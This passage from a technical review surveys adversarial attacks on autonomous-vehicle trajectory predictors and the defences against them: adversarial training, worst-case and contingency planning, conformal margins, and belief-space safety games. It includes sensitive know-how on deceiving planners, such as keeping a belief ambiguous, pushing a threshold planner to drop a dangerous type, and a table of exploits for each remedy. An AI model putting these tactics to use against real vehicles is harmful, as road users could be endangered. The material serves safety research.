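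The physical limits were a weak point of this early work. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, noted that the highest acceleration in nuScenes, one of the datasets, was over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. Positions recorded only twice a second give poor estimates of acceleration, so limits taken from such data allow impossible driving. When the researchers repeated the search by Zhang and colleagues, 9% to 14% of the resulting paths turned more sharply than a car can. With realistic limits, the search lost nearly all its effect. For AgentFormer with a map, it raised the average error from 1.83 to only 1.88 metres, compared with 2.34 under the original limits. Tan and colleagues also took their limits from the recordings, so their results may have the same problem.

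A car can cause large prediction errors while moving in physically possible ways. Cao and colleagues searched for such paths by varying acceleration and steering in a model of how a car moves, instead of shifting its recorded positions directly. The paths they found raised AgentFormer's error to 3.39 metres. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the paths and on average judged about two of them to break traffic rules. When the researchers made each path end in the same state as the recorded one, the error reached only 2.23 metres. Much of the effect therefore came from the car's position and motion at the moment of the forecast, which fits the later finding by Gibson and colleagues that predictions depend most on the latest state.

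### Planners that could respond

A wrong forecast is dangerous only if the planner acts on it and cannot recover. Zhang and colleagues reproduced one fake lane change in a simulator with Apollo 6.0 driving the victim car, and Apollo braked. This shows a planner reacting to the attack, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

Cao and colleagues ran a larger test, with two planners in 150 scenes. One followed fixed rules and kept to the middle of its lane, while the other used model predictive control and could leave the lane to avoid an obstacle. Each planner drove every scene twice, once following a single 6-second plan and once replanning every half second.

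| Outcome under attack, in 150 scenes | One 6-second plan | Replanning every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, model predictive control | 10 | 7 |
| Leaving the road, model predictive control | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the other planner's departures from the road, but neither planner became safe.

The exact counts are less reliable. The planner reacted, but the other cars replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind could not brake when the planner stopped unexpectedly, which probably added collisions. The misleading car followed a path computed beforehand and could not exploit the planner's response, which probably prevented some collisions. The published comparison has no matching counts for traffic without an attack, so it does not show how many of the failures the attack caused.

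### Patterns that trained opponents found

Hu and colleagues trained opponents that could respond to the planner throughout an encounter. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error according to a score. The opponents' score improved when the planner failed, but nobody told them how to deceive. In the simulated road crossing with a person on foot or on a Segway, the planner initially gave both types the same probability. For the first 4.4 seconds, as the car approached, the person hid their type by alternating between the movements of a pedestrian and those of a Segway rider.

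Bayes' rule explains why alternating works. In the simplest version of this crossing, the planner's model of each type was a bell curve centred on the middle of that type's range of velocities. Measured in the direction in which a Segway can travel, the centres are 0 metres per second for a pedestrian and 4 for a Segway rider. If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, observing velocity v multiplies the odds of "Segway" against "pedestrian" by

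P(v, if Segway) / P(v, if pedestrian) = exp(4(v − 2) / σ²)

At 1 metre per second the odds move towards "pedestrian", and at 3 metres per second they move towards "Segway" by the same factor. If a person alternates between the two speeds, the belief therefore returns to its starting value after every second observation. At exactly 2 metres per second the factor is 1, so a person who keeps to that speed never changes the belief. The overall change depends on the average speed, so any movement that averages 2 metres per second leaves the belief where it started, however much the speed varies.

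This connects the alternation to a second pattern, in which the opponent keeps the planner's belief about its type near 50%. Hu and colleagues describe the opponent as maintaining "strategic ambiguity" that it can exploit later. Their snapshots mark times when each type's probability was still above the threshold for the planner to guard against it, but they do not establish that the belief stayed near 50%.

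An opponent can exploit a planner's belief that two opponent types are about equally likely, but the method depends on the planner. A planner that guards only against the most likely type changes its whole safety analysis when the probability of a type passes from 49% to 51%, so an opponent who keeps the belief near even can switch the planner's behaviour with one small movement. A planner that guards against both types isn't vulnerable to this switch, but it has to avoid a larger area, so the opponent can delay it or wait until it has little room left.

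The simulation let the deceiver make any movement that suited a type the planner still considered plausible, so a simulated pedestrian could briefly move at a Segway's speed. A real pedestrian can't move that fast. In this example, though, the speed that leaves the planner's belief unchanged is 2 metres per second, exactly a pedestrian's top speed, so a real pedestrian could also stay ambiguous.

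The car, whose planner accounted for how its belief would change, ended the deception by deliberately steering left. To block it, the person moved in a direction a Segway cannot travel, which revealed that they were on foot. The car then turned right and passed in front of them.

### Whether a more accurate predictor would help

Researchers usually judge predictors by their average error on recorded traffic. Most recorded drivers are not trying to mislead anyone, so a predictor can score well while making large errors on movements that are rare in the recordings, and an opponent looks for those movements.

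An attack can even reverse which of two predictors is more accurate. On NGSIM, a set of highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues measured an average error of 2.31 metres for Trajectron++ and 5.44 metres for a simpler predictor called FQA. Under attack, the errors rose to 9.64 and 7.05 metres. FQA relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so changes to the rest of the path have little effect on it. Trajectron++ uses more of the path, which helps it predict honest drivers but also gives a dishonest driver more ways to mislead it. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the more accurate of their two predictors on Apolloscape was easier to manipulate.

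Accuracy is more useful when it comes from evidence other than the opponent's movements. Adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its average error by 22% in ordinary traffic and by 31% under attack, because an opponent cannot change the road by driving differently. Evidence that the opponent cannot avoid giving would also help. In the half-second crossing, recognising the turn half a second earlier would have been enough. But if drivers who will turn and drivers who will yield move identically until then, no predictor can use their motion to tell them apart.

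A forecast can be reasonable and still be exploitable. Suppose 1,000 drivers slow down in a certain way at an intersection and 950 of them yield, so the correct forecast is a 95% chance of yielding. Ten more drivers then learn to mimic this slowing and turn instead of yielding. The correct forecast falls only to 94%, because 950 of the 1,010 drivers still yield. A predictor retrained on all this traffic would be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities would match how often drivers yield, but it would still assign a 94% chance of yielding to each of the ten drivers who turn.

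The attack studies do not separate this kind of exploitation from faults in the predictor, because they compare the forecast with what the recorded car did next. If the altered path drifts left but the recorded car continues straight, a forecast of a lane change counts as an error, although a careful human driver might have expected one too. Cao and colleagues recognised this difficulty and kept the altered paths close to the originals to preserve their meaning. If a movement of a few centimetres completely changes the forecast, the predictor is probably at fault and better training may help, but there is less to fix if the predictor has correctly learned that the movement makes a lane change more likely.

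### Training predictors on misleading motion

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate misleading examples and train the predictor on them. Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on their own attacks. This cut its average error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing a little over half of the 1.56 metres the attacks had added. The share of forecasts that missed the car's true path by more than a set margin fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack, but rose in ordinary traffic from 28.2% to 35.1%, nearly the rate under attack.

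The loss of accuracy in ordinary traffic depended on the quality of the misleading examples. Training on examples from the older search, which included impossible paths, raised the miss rate in ordinary traffic further, to 37.8%, and gave less protection. Extra training examples can also improve accuracy. When Cao and colleagues added realistic variations on recorded paths, generated without trying to mislead the predictor, its average error in ordinary traffic fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres.

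Zhang and colleagues tested simpler defences on Apolloscape. They noticed that misleading paths changed acceleration unusually often, so they trained predictors on randomly disturbed paths, smoothed the paths before forecasting, or did both. In these tests, the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it.

| Defence | Change in error under attack | Change in error in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
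| Retraining on disturbed and smoothed paths | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only paths that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

The detector flagged paths whose acceleration varied too much. It caught 88% of the misleading paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one driver in a thousand were misleading, it would raise about 300 false alarms for each misleading driver it caught. That may be tolerable if an alarm only leads to some smoothing, but it would not be if the planner braked at every alarm.

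These defences work best against the jerky paths that early attacks produced. In the fake lane change, retraining reduced the planned braking from 12 to 6 metres per second squared. When the opponent hid a real lane change, retraining did not help, because the car moved smoothly and naturally during the critical seconds. The published figures describe predictors from 2022 or earlier, and retraining may remove a different amount of error from newer ones.

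## Partial remedies: worst cases, contingencies, reactive predictions and statistical margins

Retraining removes only part of the effect of misleading movements, so researchers have also changed how planners use predictions. A planner can guard against everything an opponent could do, prepare for several types of opponent at once, forecast how the opponent will react to each possible plan, or keep a safety margin based on past prediction errors. All four methods prevent some failures, but each still relies on an assumption that an opponent may be able to make false or exploit.

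### Guarding against every type

A worst-case planner does not use the belief, so misleading movements cannot make its plans less cautious. It uses everyone's current position and speed, along with the physical limits of every type, to compute a plan that avoids every place the opponent could reach in time.

This protection requires the planner to avoid a lot of space. In the earlier crossing example, the person could be a pedestrian, with a top speed of 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, with a top speed of 8 metres per second. A planner that guards against both must avoid a 10-metre stretch one second ahead, from 2 metres behind the person's current position to 8 metres in front, and a 20-metre stretch two seconds ahead. If it knew the person was on foot, the stretches would be 4 and 8 metres.

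Such regions can leave a robot with nowhere to go. Suppose a robot has to pass a pedestrian standing in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The pedestrian can step sideways at 2 metres per second, fast enough to reach either wall within a second. If the robot needs longer than that to get past, it has no gap that is guaranteed to stay open, so it waits even though almost any pedestrian would let it by. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, after a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause on robots in dense crowds.

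A robot can also freeze when its forecasts are accurate. *INTERACT* attributes the problem to forecasts that do not depend on the robot's own plan, and so leave out the possibility that people will make room for it. In a crowd where gaps open only when someone steps aside, even a perfect forecast of what people will do while the robot stands still shows no gaps, so greater accuracy would not help.

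A worst-case guarantee also holds only within the limits the designers chose. A planner that allows for speeds up to 8 metres per second has no guarantee against someone moving at 12. Designers can reduce freezing by tightening the limits, as Batkovic and colleagues did when they assumed that pedestrians stay close to pavements and crossings. But an opponent may break the tighter limits. An opponent who stays within them cannot draw the planner into danger, but can hold it up for as long as they like by standing near its path.

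### Branching over types

Contingency planning tries to keep the planner moving while it is still uncertain. The planner takes in the possible types and their probabilities and computes a plan shaped like a tree. The shared first part lasts until the planner expects to know the opponent's type, and a separate branch for each type follows. For an oncoming driver who may yield or turn, the planner minimises

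P(yield) × C(shared part, yield branch) + P(turn) × C(shared part, turn branch)

where C is the cost of a plan if the driver is of that type. Each branch must also avoid a collision with its own type. Unlike a planner that compares only fixed sequences, a contingency planner can recognise the value of a first move that keeps both branches open.

In the half-second crossing, a planner that always kept the turn branch would brake in time, because the two branches share their first command and the turn branch needs full braking at 10 metres. But evidence rarely reduces a type's probability to exactly zero, so a planner that kept every branch with a nonzero probability would guard against almost as much as a worst-case planner.

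A threshold planner avoids this by guarding only against types whose current probability is above a threshold. It drops the rest for the whole plan, although they can return at the next replan. An opponent can exploit this delay. Suppose the crossing planner uses a 5% threshold and is 20 metres from the zone, with a 30% probability that the opponent will turn. As in the earlier belief-updating example, braking triples the odds of yielding and not braking halves them.

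| Distance to zone (m) | Latest observation | Probability of turning | Guards against a turn? | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none yet | 30% | yes | hold speed, brake at 10 m if necessary |
| 15 | opponent brakes | 12.5% | yes | hold speed, brake at 10 m if necessary |
| 10 | opponent brakes | 4.5% | no | hold speed |
| 5 | opponent does not brake | 8.7% | yes | brake fully |

The opponent needs to push the turn's probability below the threshold only once, at the last point where the planner could have stopped. A single contrary observation then brings the turn back into the plan, but the car can no longer stop before the zone. With a threshold of 1%, the opponent would have to brake four times instead of two, but a single observation would still bring the turn back.

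The planner also assumes a fixed time at which it will learn the opponent's type, but an opponent who sees that the planner is waiting for a sign can withhold it. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) classes contingency planners with methods that predict first and plan afterwards, because their forecasts ignore the planner's influence on other drivers.

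### Forecasts that depend on the plan

Plan-conditioned prediction takes a candidate plan and the recent traffic as input and predicts how other people would respond to that plan. For the robot in the corridor, it might predict that the pedestrian will step aside as the robot moves to one side. This creates a circular dependency, because choosing a plan requires a forecast, which itself requires a plan.

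Mustafa and colleagues deal with the circularity by trying many plans. Their planner randomly varies its current plan and simulates several possible futures for groups of similar variations. The simulations use SMART, a neural network that generates traffic one short movement at a time. Each car's next movement depends on what all the cars have just done, including the planner's own car. The planner scores each variation by its expected cost and collision risk, then averages the variations, giving far more weight to those with better scores.

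*INTERACT* uses SMART more sparingly. It creates five rough plans, each with a different intention, such as changing lanes early or staying behind. It forecasts the traffic's reaction to each plan once, then adjusts the plan in detail while keeping that forecast fixed. This works if other drivers respond to the intention and not to the exact path. The planner penalizes moving far from the rough plan, where the forecast may no longer apply.

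Tests in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, compared the planner with and without the penalty on a set of difficult scenarios and on 30 hand-built lane changes. Without the penalty, the planner made more progress, by 4.0 points on the difficult scenarios. But the share of scenarios in which it left enough time before a possible collision fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 points in the lane changes, or about two of the 30. Even with no opponent misleading it, the planner had found plans that looked good only because its forecast had not been updated to reflect them.

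In these tests, plan-conditioned forecasts improved progress more than safety. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary learned forecasts, the planner's overall score in the lane changes fell by 4.36 points, mainly because it made less progress. Its scores for avoiding collisions and for keeping enough time to avoid them did not change. On the difficult scenarios, the planner scored 0.14 points higher with the ordinary forecasts.

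Conditioning can also make a planner too aggressive. Mustafa and colleagues explain that conditioning treats the planner as a leader and everyone else as followers, so the planner may rely on others giving way. Training data may add to the problem, because recorded drivers mostly merge when someone is letting them in, and few of them crash. A network may therefore learn that merging makes other drivers slow down.

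The experiments compared the method with four simpler versions that used the same prediction network and basic planner. Each scenario had 20 simulated encounters, with other drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Forecast | On-ramp collisions | Time to merge | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planner's plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
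| Responds only to the previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| One most likely response to each candidate plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
| Several responses, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |
| Full method | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |

On the ramp, the three simpler conditioned versions merged faster than the planner that ignored its own influence, but they collided more often. In one encounter, two of them collided because they overestimated the probability that the approaching driver would yield. The full method considers several responses and lets their probabilities change along the plan. It can therefore favor an assertive first move because that move is predicted to reveal whether the other driver will yield.

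With only 20 runs, each collision adds 5 percentage points to the measured rate. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without one, so the advantage over the 10% baseline is much less certain than over the 25% one. In a third scenario, a lane merge, the full method succeeded 75% of the time and the others between 37.5% and 62.5%. These results are harder to interpret because rates such as 37.5% and 62.5% are impossible with the stated 20 runs.

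Even in the full method, a candidate plan does not depend on what the planner would observe later. Each plan is a fixed sequence of commands, which the planner scores against all the simulated responses together. The planner can therefore favour a first move that should make the other driver more predictable, but it does not plan different later moves for a driver who yields and one who does not.

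The forecast also relies on a fixed link between the planner's move and other people's responses. An opponent can slow down when the planner edges forward, as a cooperative driver would, then close the gap once the planner has committed to the move. The simulated drivers varied in how cooperative they were, but none pretended to cooperate, so the 0% collision rate is little evidence that the planner is safe against this tactic.

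### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to calculate how much extra distance to keep. It requires a predictor, a set of encounters not used to train that predictor, and a failure rate α that the designers accept. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard calculation before adapting it to people who react to the planner.

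For each held-out encounter, the designers compare the predicted path with the real one and record the largest distance between them at any moment. They sort these errors and choose the kth smallest as the margin. With N encounters,

k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose there are 99 recorded encounters with pedestrians and α is 10%, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 metres, the planner assumes the next pedestrian will stay within 0.7 metres of the predicted path. If it normally keeps 0.8 metres away from people, it now keeps 1.5 metres away from each predicted position.

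The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If nothing distinguishes the next encounter from the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, although a poor predictor produces a larger margin. At α = 10%, the designers need at least nine recorded encounters to get a finite margin.

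The calibration encounters, which set the margin, must be exchangeable with the encounters in which the planner uses it. Encounters are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as it is when they are drawn independently from the same population.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected, and an unlucky set can give too small a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by subtracting √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) from α, where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 encounters, this lowers α to about 6.1%. The margin is then the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

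### How a new plan voids the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the planner's behaviour changes how other people behave. Suppose designers record pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and compute a margin from the prediction errors. If the car then drives faster, some pedestrians who would have crossed may wait, and others may run. The new encounters come from a different population than the recorded ones, so a new error is not equally likely to take every rank.

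Adding a statistical margin to a planner may be enough to change the behaviour the margin was based on. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) considers designers who collect their first data with a planner that keeps no extra margin, then compute a margin from that data and add it to the planner. The planner now leaves more room, and other people respond to this, so their behaviour no longer matches the data used to compute the margin. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift because the change comes from within the system.

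Recalibrating once does not solve the problem. New data give a new margin, which leads to a new plan, and people may respond differently to that plan too. The margin is always based on how people reacted to the previous plan.

### Widening the margin for each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the reaction to the next plan. They divide the process into episodes. The planner uses one plan for many encounters in each episode, and the designers then calculate a new margin and plan. The first margin must be wide enough to be safe without any data from these episodes. The researchers consider this requirement realistic because designers can choose a very large margin.

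The allowance depends on a limit to how strongly the other agent can react. If the planner changes its position or command slightly, the other agent's next state may change by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Applying this limit step by step over a whole encounter gives

largest shift in the other agent's path ≤ β × largest change in the planner's commands

The multiplier β can become very large over long encounters. It contains the sum 1 + c + c² + …, with one term per time step, where c limits how fast a difference in the other agent's state can grow. If c is 1.05, the sum is about 48 for 25 steps and 209 for 50. The researchers suggest that designers could estimate β from data, which may give a smaller value, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

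Let q be the margin that the latest encounters would justify if nobody's behaviour changed. The next margin must cover q and the largest possible shift:

new margin ≥ q + β × change in commands

The change in commands depends on the new margin, so the designers can't calculate the right-hand side directly. They can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality, or they can assume a limit on how much the plan changes when the margin changes. Multiplying that limit by β gives κ, the most that the other agent's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If r is the present margin, the condition becomes

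new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − r|

When κ is less than 1, the smallest acceptable margin is (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is no larger than r, and (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is larger.

Suppose the present margin is 2 metres, the latest encounters justify 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.25. The next margin is (0.8 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. The planner keeps more than 0.8 metres because the smaller margin will change its plan, and the other person's path may shift by up to 0.24 metres in response. If the latest encounters had justified 2.3 metres, the next margin would be 2.4 metres.

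This gives a guarantee for every episode, not just the end of the process. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration encounters, the other agent will stay within the new margin with probability at least 1 − α, and a plan that respects it will be safe with at least the same probability. The planner must also be able to find such a plan.

A proof shows that the margin settles if κ is below 1/3, if the largest commonly acceptable errors depend smoothly on the margin, and if updating leaves some margin unchanged. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from that margin by at most 2κ / (1 − κ). At κ = 0.25, the distance falls by at least a third each time. At κ = 1/3, the factor reaches 1 and the proof no longer guarantees any improvement.

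The limit on reactions suits a pedestrian who drifts a little further away when a car comes a little closer, but not a driver who turns left whenever the gap is at least 4 seconds. That driver waits if the gap is 3.9 seconds and crosses if it is 4.1, so a tiny change in the planner's speed can move their path by many metres. Any valid β would be enormous, and the margin might then cover the whole intersection.

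Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also describe their method as an open-loop planner. In its basic form, it chooses all its commands before an encounter and learns only between episodes. It can therefore adapt to how pedestrians generally respond, but not to what a particular pedestrian does during the encounter.

### Results with pedestrians and quadcopters

The researchers first simulated a car and a pedestrian over 50 steps of a tenth of a second. The pedestrian walked steadily but moved away as the car approached. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. Each episode contained 1,000 encounters, and the target was for 90% of pedestrians to stay within the margin.

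With the widened margins, the pedestrian stayed within the margin at least as often as the target required. The margin shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78, close to the planner's ordinary minimum clearance of 0.8. In a version that recalibrated each time but left out the allowance for the next plan, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the margin fell almost to zero in early episodes and recovered only once the margin had stopped changing much. Two versions that kept their original error estimates settled on margins of about 0.54, and the share fell almost to zero in those as well.

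These failures show that the guarantee on the predicted path can fail completely, but they do not mean that the car hit nearly every pedestrian. Pedestrians react to the car by moving away from it, which the predictor does not account for, so they can leave the predicted region without being in danger.

The second study simulated a quadcopter flying among five others. The margin started at 8 metres, fell to 3.82 metres after one update and reached about 1 metre by the fifth. The initial encounters justified a margin of about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres, for the first update. As the margin shrank, the quadcopter flew more directly, and its progress score rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

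The general proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3. The margin still settled at κ = 0.6, which is consistent with the proof because the 1/3 limit accounts for updates that enlarge the margin. When an update shrinks the margin, the corresponding factor in the proof is 2κ / (1 + κ), or 0.75 at κ = 0.6, so the margin still moves closer to its final value.

This study gives little evidence that widening the margin prevents collisions. No collisions occurred under any of the four calibration methods, including the one that made no allowance for the next plan. The study explains that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where all of them did so, and therefore barely changed their behaviour when the margin changed. Tests with quadcopters that try to avoid collisions are a poor measure of how well the margin protects against an opponent.

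### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle without adding an allowance at each step. They collect encounters, compute margins from them, run the planner with those margins to collect new encounters, and continue until behaviour stops changing. Their planner also replans during an encounter and uses a separate margin for each number of steps ahead.

The process provably converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. One is how much the margins change when behaviour changes, and the other is how much behaviour changes when the margins change. Each round then changes behaviour less than the one before. Once behaviour has settled, the calibration encounters and later encounters come from the same population, so the usual guarantee applies again.

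Until then, the planner runs with margins based on how people responded to its previous version. This matters more on a road than in a simulator, because real people would take part in the early rounds. Binny and Dixit tested their method in simulations with two or three agents and report success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods. Their proof also assumes smooth reactions, an assumption they acknowledge is easiest to justify when the planner's constraints do not switch abruptly.

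*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the allowance for each update to teams of robots. A change in one robot's margin can alter the movements of the whole team, so the method limits how much the errors of each class of robot can grow when any margin changes. If no new set of margins satisfies these limits, the team returns to its original, more cautious margins.

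In one of their simulations, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with 300 missions before each update. The full method kept errors within the margins in more than 90% of missions, as intended. Without the allowance for changing margins, that share fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. When each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins, the share for the drones also fell below the target after the fifth round.

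In a second simulation, six drones shared a load. The researchers first calculated limits on how sensitive the errors could be to changes in the margins, and every sensitivity they measured was below these limits. They could calculate the limits because they knew how the drones worked and what rules the drones followed. The drones also cooperated to adjust their margins. A self-driving car has no comparable knowledge of the driver facing it, who may want the car's margin to be too small.

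### Good behaviour during calibration

The allowance for a new plan covers changes in behaviour that the planner causes, but not an opponent's independent change of strategy. If the planner uses the same plan in two successive episodes, the change in commands is zero, and so is the allowance. An opponent who stayed within 0.3 metres of the predicted path throughout calibration can then step 2 metres into the planner's path, and the calculation doesn't account for that move.

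Calibration can help such an opponent. While the opponent behaves well, prediction errors are small, so the margin is small and the planner passes closer, where a sudden deviation is more dangerous. The next calibration may barely change the margin, since one deviation among 1,000 encounters can move it by only about one place in the sorted list of errors.

Opponents may not need to change their behaviour. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drivers in the calibration set are hostile and produce the 50 largest errors. With the researchers' settings, the margin is the 939th smallest error, which comes from one of the 950 ordinary drivers. If 5% of later drivers are also hostile, all of them can leave the predicted region while the guarantee of at least 90% coverage still holds. The guarantee limits how many encounters go wrong, but hostile drivers can choose which ones do and how badly.

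A smaller α would require more data and larger margins, and the result would still apply only to the drivers who took part in calibration. To cover everything an opponent could physically do, designers would have to return to worst-case limits and risk freezing the robot. None of these remedies involves calculating how an opponent could steer the planner's belief during an encounter.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | How an opponent can use it |
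|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | The physical limits of every type | Stay near the path and keep the planner waiting |
| Threshold planning | The types it guards against during a plan | Appear harmless until the planner drops the dangerous type |
| Contingency planning | The time by which it expects to know the type | Withhold any sign of intention |
| Plan-conditioned prediction | How others respond to a given plan | Give way at first, then close the gap |
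| Conformal margin, calibrated once | The spread of prediction errors | React differently once the planner changes |
| Conformal margin, updated by episode | The strength and form of the other agent's reactions | Behave well during calibration, then deviate |

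## Treating the belief as part of the state

Hu and colleagues account for an opponent's influence on the belief by letting the belief change during a plan, as positions and speeds do. A planner is belief-aware if its safety analysis covers the physical state and the belief together in this way.

Part of the idea predates *Deception Game*. Hu recounts that in 2021, Bajcsy and colleagues combined the physical state with a robot's estimate of a person's characteristics to calculate how quickly the robot could learn those characteristics. The robot in that analysis only observed, while *Deception Game* also covers what a robot can learn by moving.

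### One state for motion and belief

Let x be the physical state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, u the planner's action and a the opponent's. A model of motion gives the next physical state:

xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ, aₙ)

The planner makes an observation y of what the opponent did and updates its belief b:

yₙ₊₁ = h(xₙ, aₙ)

bₙ₊₁ = g(bₙ, yₙ₊₁)

The joint state z = (x, b) puts the physical state and the belief side by side, and the three rules combine into one:

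zₙ₊₁ = F(zₙ, uₙ, aₙ)

The published version adds bounded disturbances to the motion and the measurements, and the safety analysis assumes the worst about those too.

In the road crossing with a pedestrian or a Segway rider, the joint state has eight numbers. Five describe the car, two give the person's position, and one is the probability that the person is on foot. The probability that the person is on a Segway is one minus that, so the state doesn't include it separately.

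The planner can use the joint state even when the opponent's type is unknown. The belief update is part of the planner's own software, so the planner can calculate how any action by the opponent would change its belief. In the earlier belief-updating example, it can calculate before the opponent brakes that braking would move the odds of yielding from 4:1 to 12:1. This calculation is correct even if 12:1 is a poor estimate of what the driver intends, because it only predicts the planner's own belief.

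### Which actions the opponent may take

Each type θ has a set A(θ, x) of actions that an opponent of that type can take in physical state x. Hu and colleagues build the admissible actions from the types that have at least a threshold probability ε:

Â(z) = every action that belongs to A(θ, x) for at least one type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The inference assumption is that the opponent's next action always belongs to this set, meaning the opponent never takes an action that only types below the threshold could explain.

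The assumption is about how early the planner notices what people are doing, because people do not check a car's beliefs before they act. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts out nearly certain that people do not cross highways. The assumption is that by the time someone begins to cross, the robot will have seen enough of their movements to treat crossing as a real possibility.

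A type that falls below the threshold can return later, and the safety analysis accounts for this in advance.

The threshold reflects how much the designers trust the belief update. They can set it by testing the update on many recorded encounters, or by using the prediction software's stated reliability, if it has one. A higher threshold removes more of the opponent's actions, which gives the planner more freedom but makes the assumption easier to break. With m types, a threshold above 1/m could leave no admissible actions, because every type's probability might fall below it at once.

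The belief update and the sets of actions are separate parts of the design, so the update may give every speed some probability even though the sets have hard limits.

### The ordinary equation

The safety analysis is a game between the planner and the opponent. In its ordinary form, which leaves out the belief, it uses two measures of the physical state. The safety margin s(x) is negative in a failure state and zero or more everywhere else. The target margin r(x) is negative until the planner reaches its target, such as the far side of the intersection, and zero or more once it is there. The value of a state is then

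V(x) = min{ s(x), max{ r(x), max over u of min over a of V(f(x, u, a)) } }

The inner minimum, over a, picks the opponent's most damaging action. The opponent chooses second, so it can react to the planner's current action. The outer maximum, over u, picks the planner's action whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that holding speed leads to a state worth 3 if the other car waits and −1 if it turns, while braking leads to a state worth 1 in both cases. The worst outcome is −1 for holding speed and 1 for braking, so the planner brakes, and continuing the game is worth 1.

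The next maximum takes the larger of this result and r(x), so the planner can count the game as won once it has reached the target, whatever happens afterwards. The outermost minimum caps the value at the present safety margin, so a later success cannot make up for a collision now.

Game theorists call this an Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. They can solve it by working backwards. With no moves left, a state's value is the smaller of s(x) and r(x). Those values determine each state's value with one move left, and so on until extra moves no longer change the result. If a state's value is zero or more, the planner can reach the target from there without failing, whatever the opponent does.

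### The belief-space equation

Hu and colleagues replace the physical state with the joint state and limit the opponent to the admissible actions:

V(z) = min{ s(x), max{ r(x), max over u of min over a in Â(z) of V(F(z, u, a)) } }

The maxima and minima have the same roles as before. The margins still depend only on the physical state, since being wrong about a driver is not itself a failure. The belief affects the value only through the actions it makes admissible, now or later in the game.

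A threshold planner also starts with Â(z), but it keeps that set fixed while it solves the ordinary equation. Its plan therefore doesn't account for types that may return to the set or types that the next few observations would remove.

In his 2026 paper, Hu uses a version without a target:

V(z) = min{ s(x), max over u of min over a in Â(z) of V(F(z, u, a)) }

The safe set is then the set of joint states with a value of zero or more. The versions with and without a target differ when an opponent can stall. If the planner can always stop in time but can never be sure of getting through, its state has a value of zero or more without a target but a negative value with one.

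### The guarantee and its condition

Hu and colleagues show that a planner starting in a joint state with V(z) ≥ 0 has a strategy for reaching the target without failing, provided that the opponent's action belongs to Â(z) at every step. The strategy comes from the maximum over u in the equation.

The part about avoiding failure follows by induction. If V(z) ≥ 0, the outermost minimum implies s(x) ≥ 0, so the planner is not in a failure state. If the planner has not yet arrived, it has an action that keeps the value at zero or more against every admissible opponent action. The same argument then applies at the next step, with whatever belief the planner holds then.

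As in the work of Batkovic and colleagues, the planner always has an acceptable plan, but here new information may make the constraints stricter. The forbidden region can grow when an opponent type becomes plausible again. This is safe because the planner enters only states from which it would still have an acceptable plan.

The guarantee holds even against an opponent that knows the planner's software, current belief and present action. But it requires solving the equation exactly, and the inference assumption must hold at every step.

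With a threshold of zero, every type satisfies b(θ) ≥ 0, so Â(z) always contains every action of every type. The belief then has no effect on the margins, the motion or the admissible actions, so V(z) is the same for every belief. The belief-space equation reduces to the ordinary one, which gives the worst-case planner.

Raising the threshold above zero can only remove opponent actions from those the planner considers, so the computed safe set never shrinks. A belief-aware planner therefore accepts every physical state that the worst-case planner accepts, and usually others. The safety of those extra states depends on the inference assumption.

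### Moving to reveal and moving to hide

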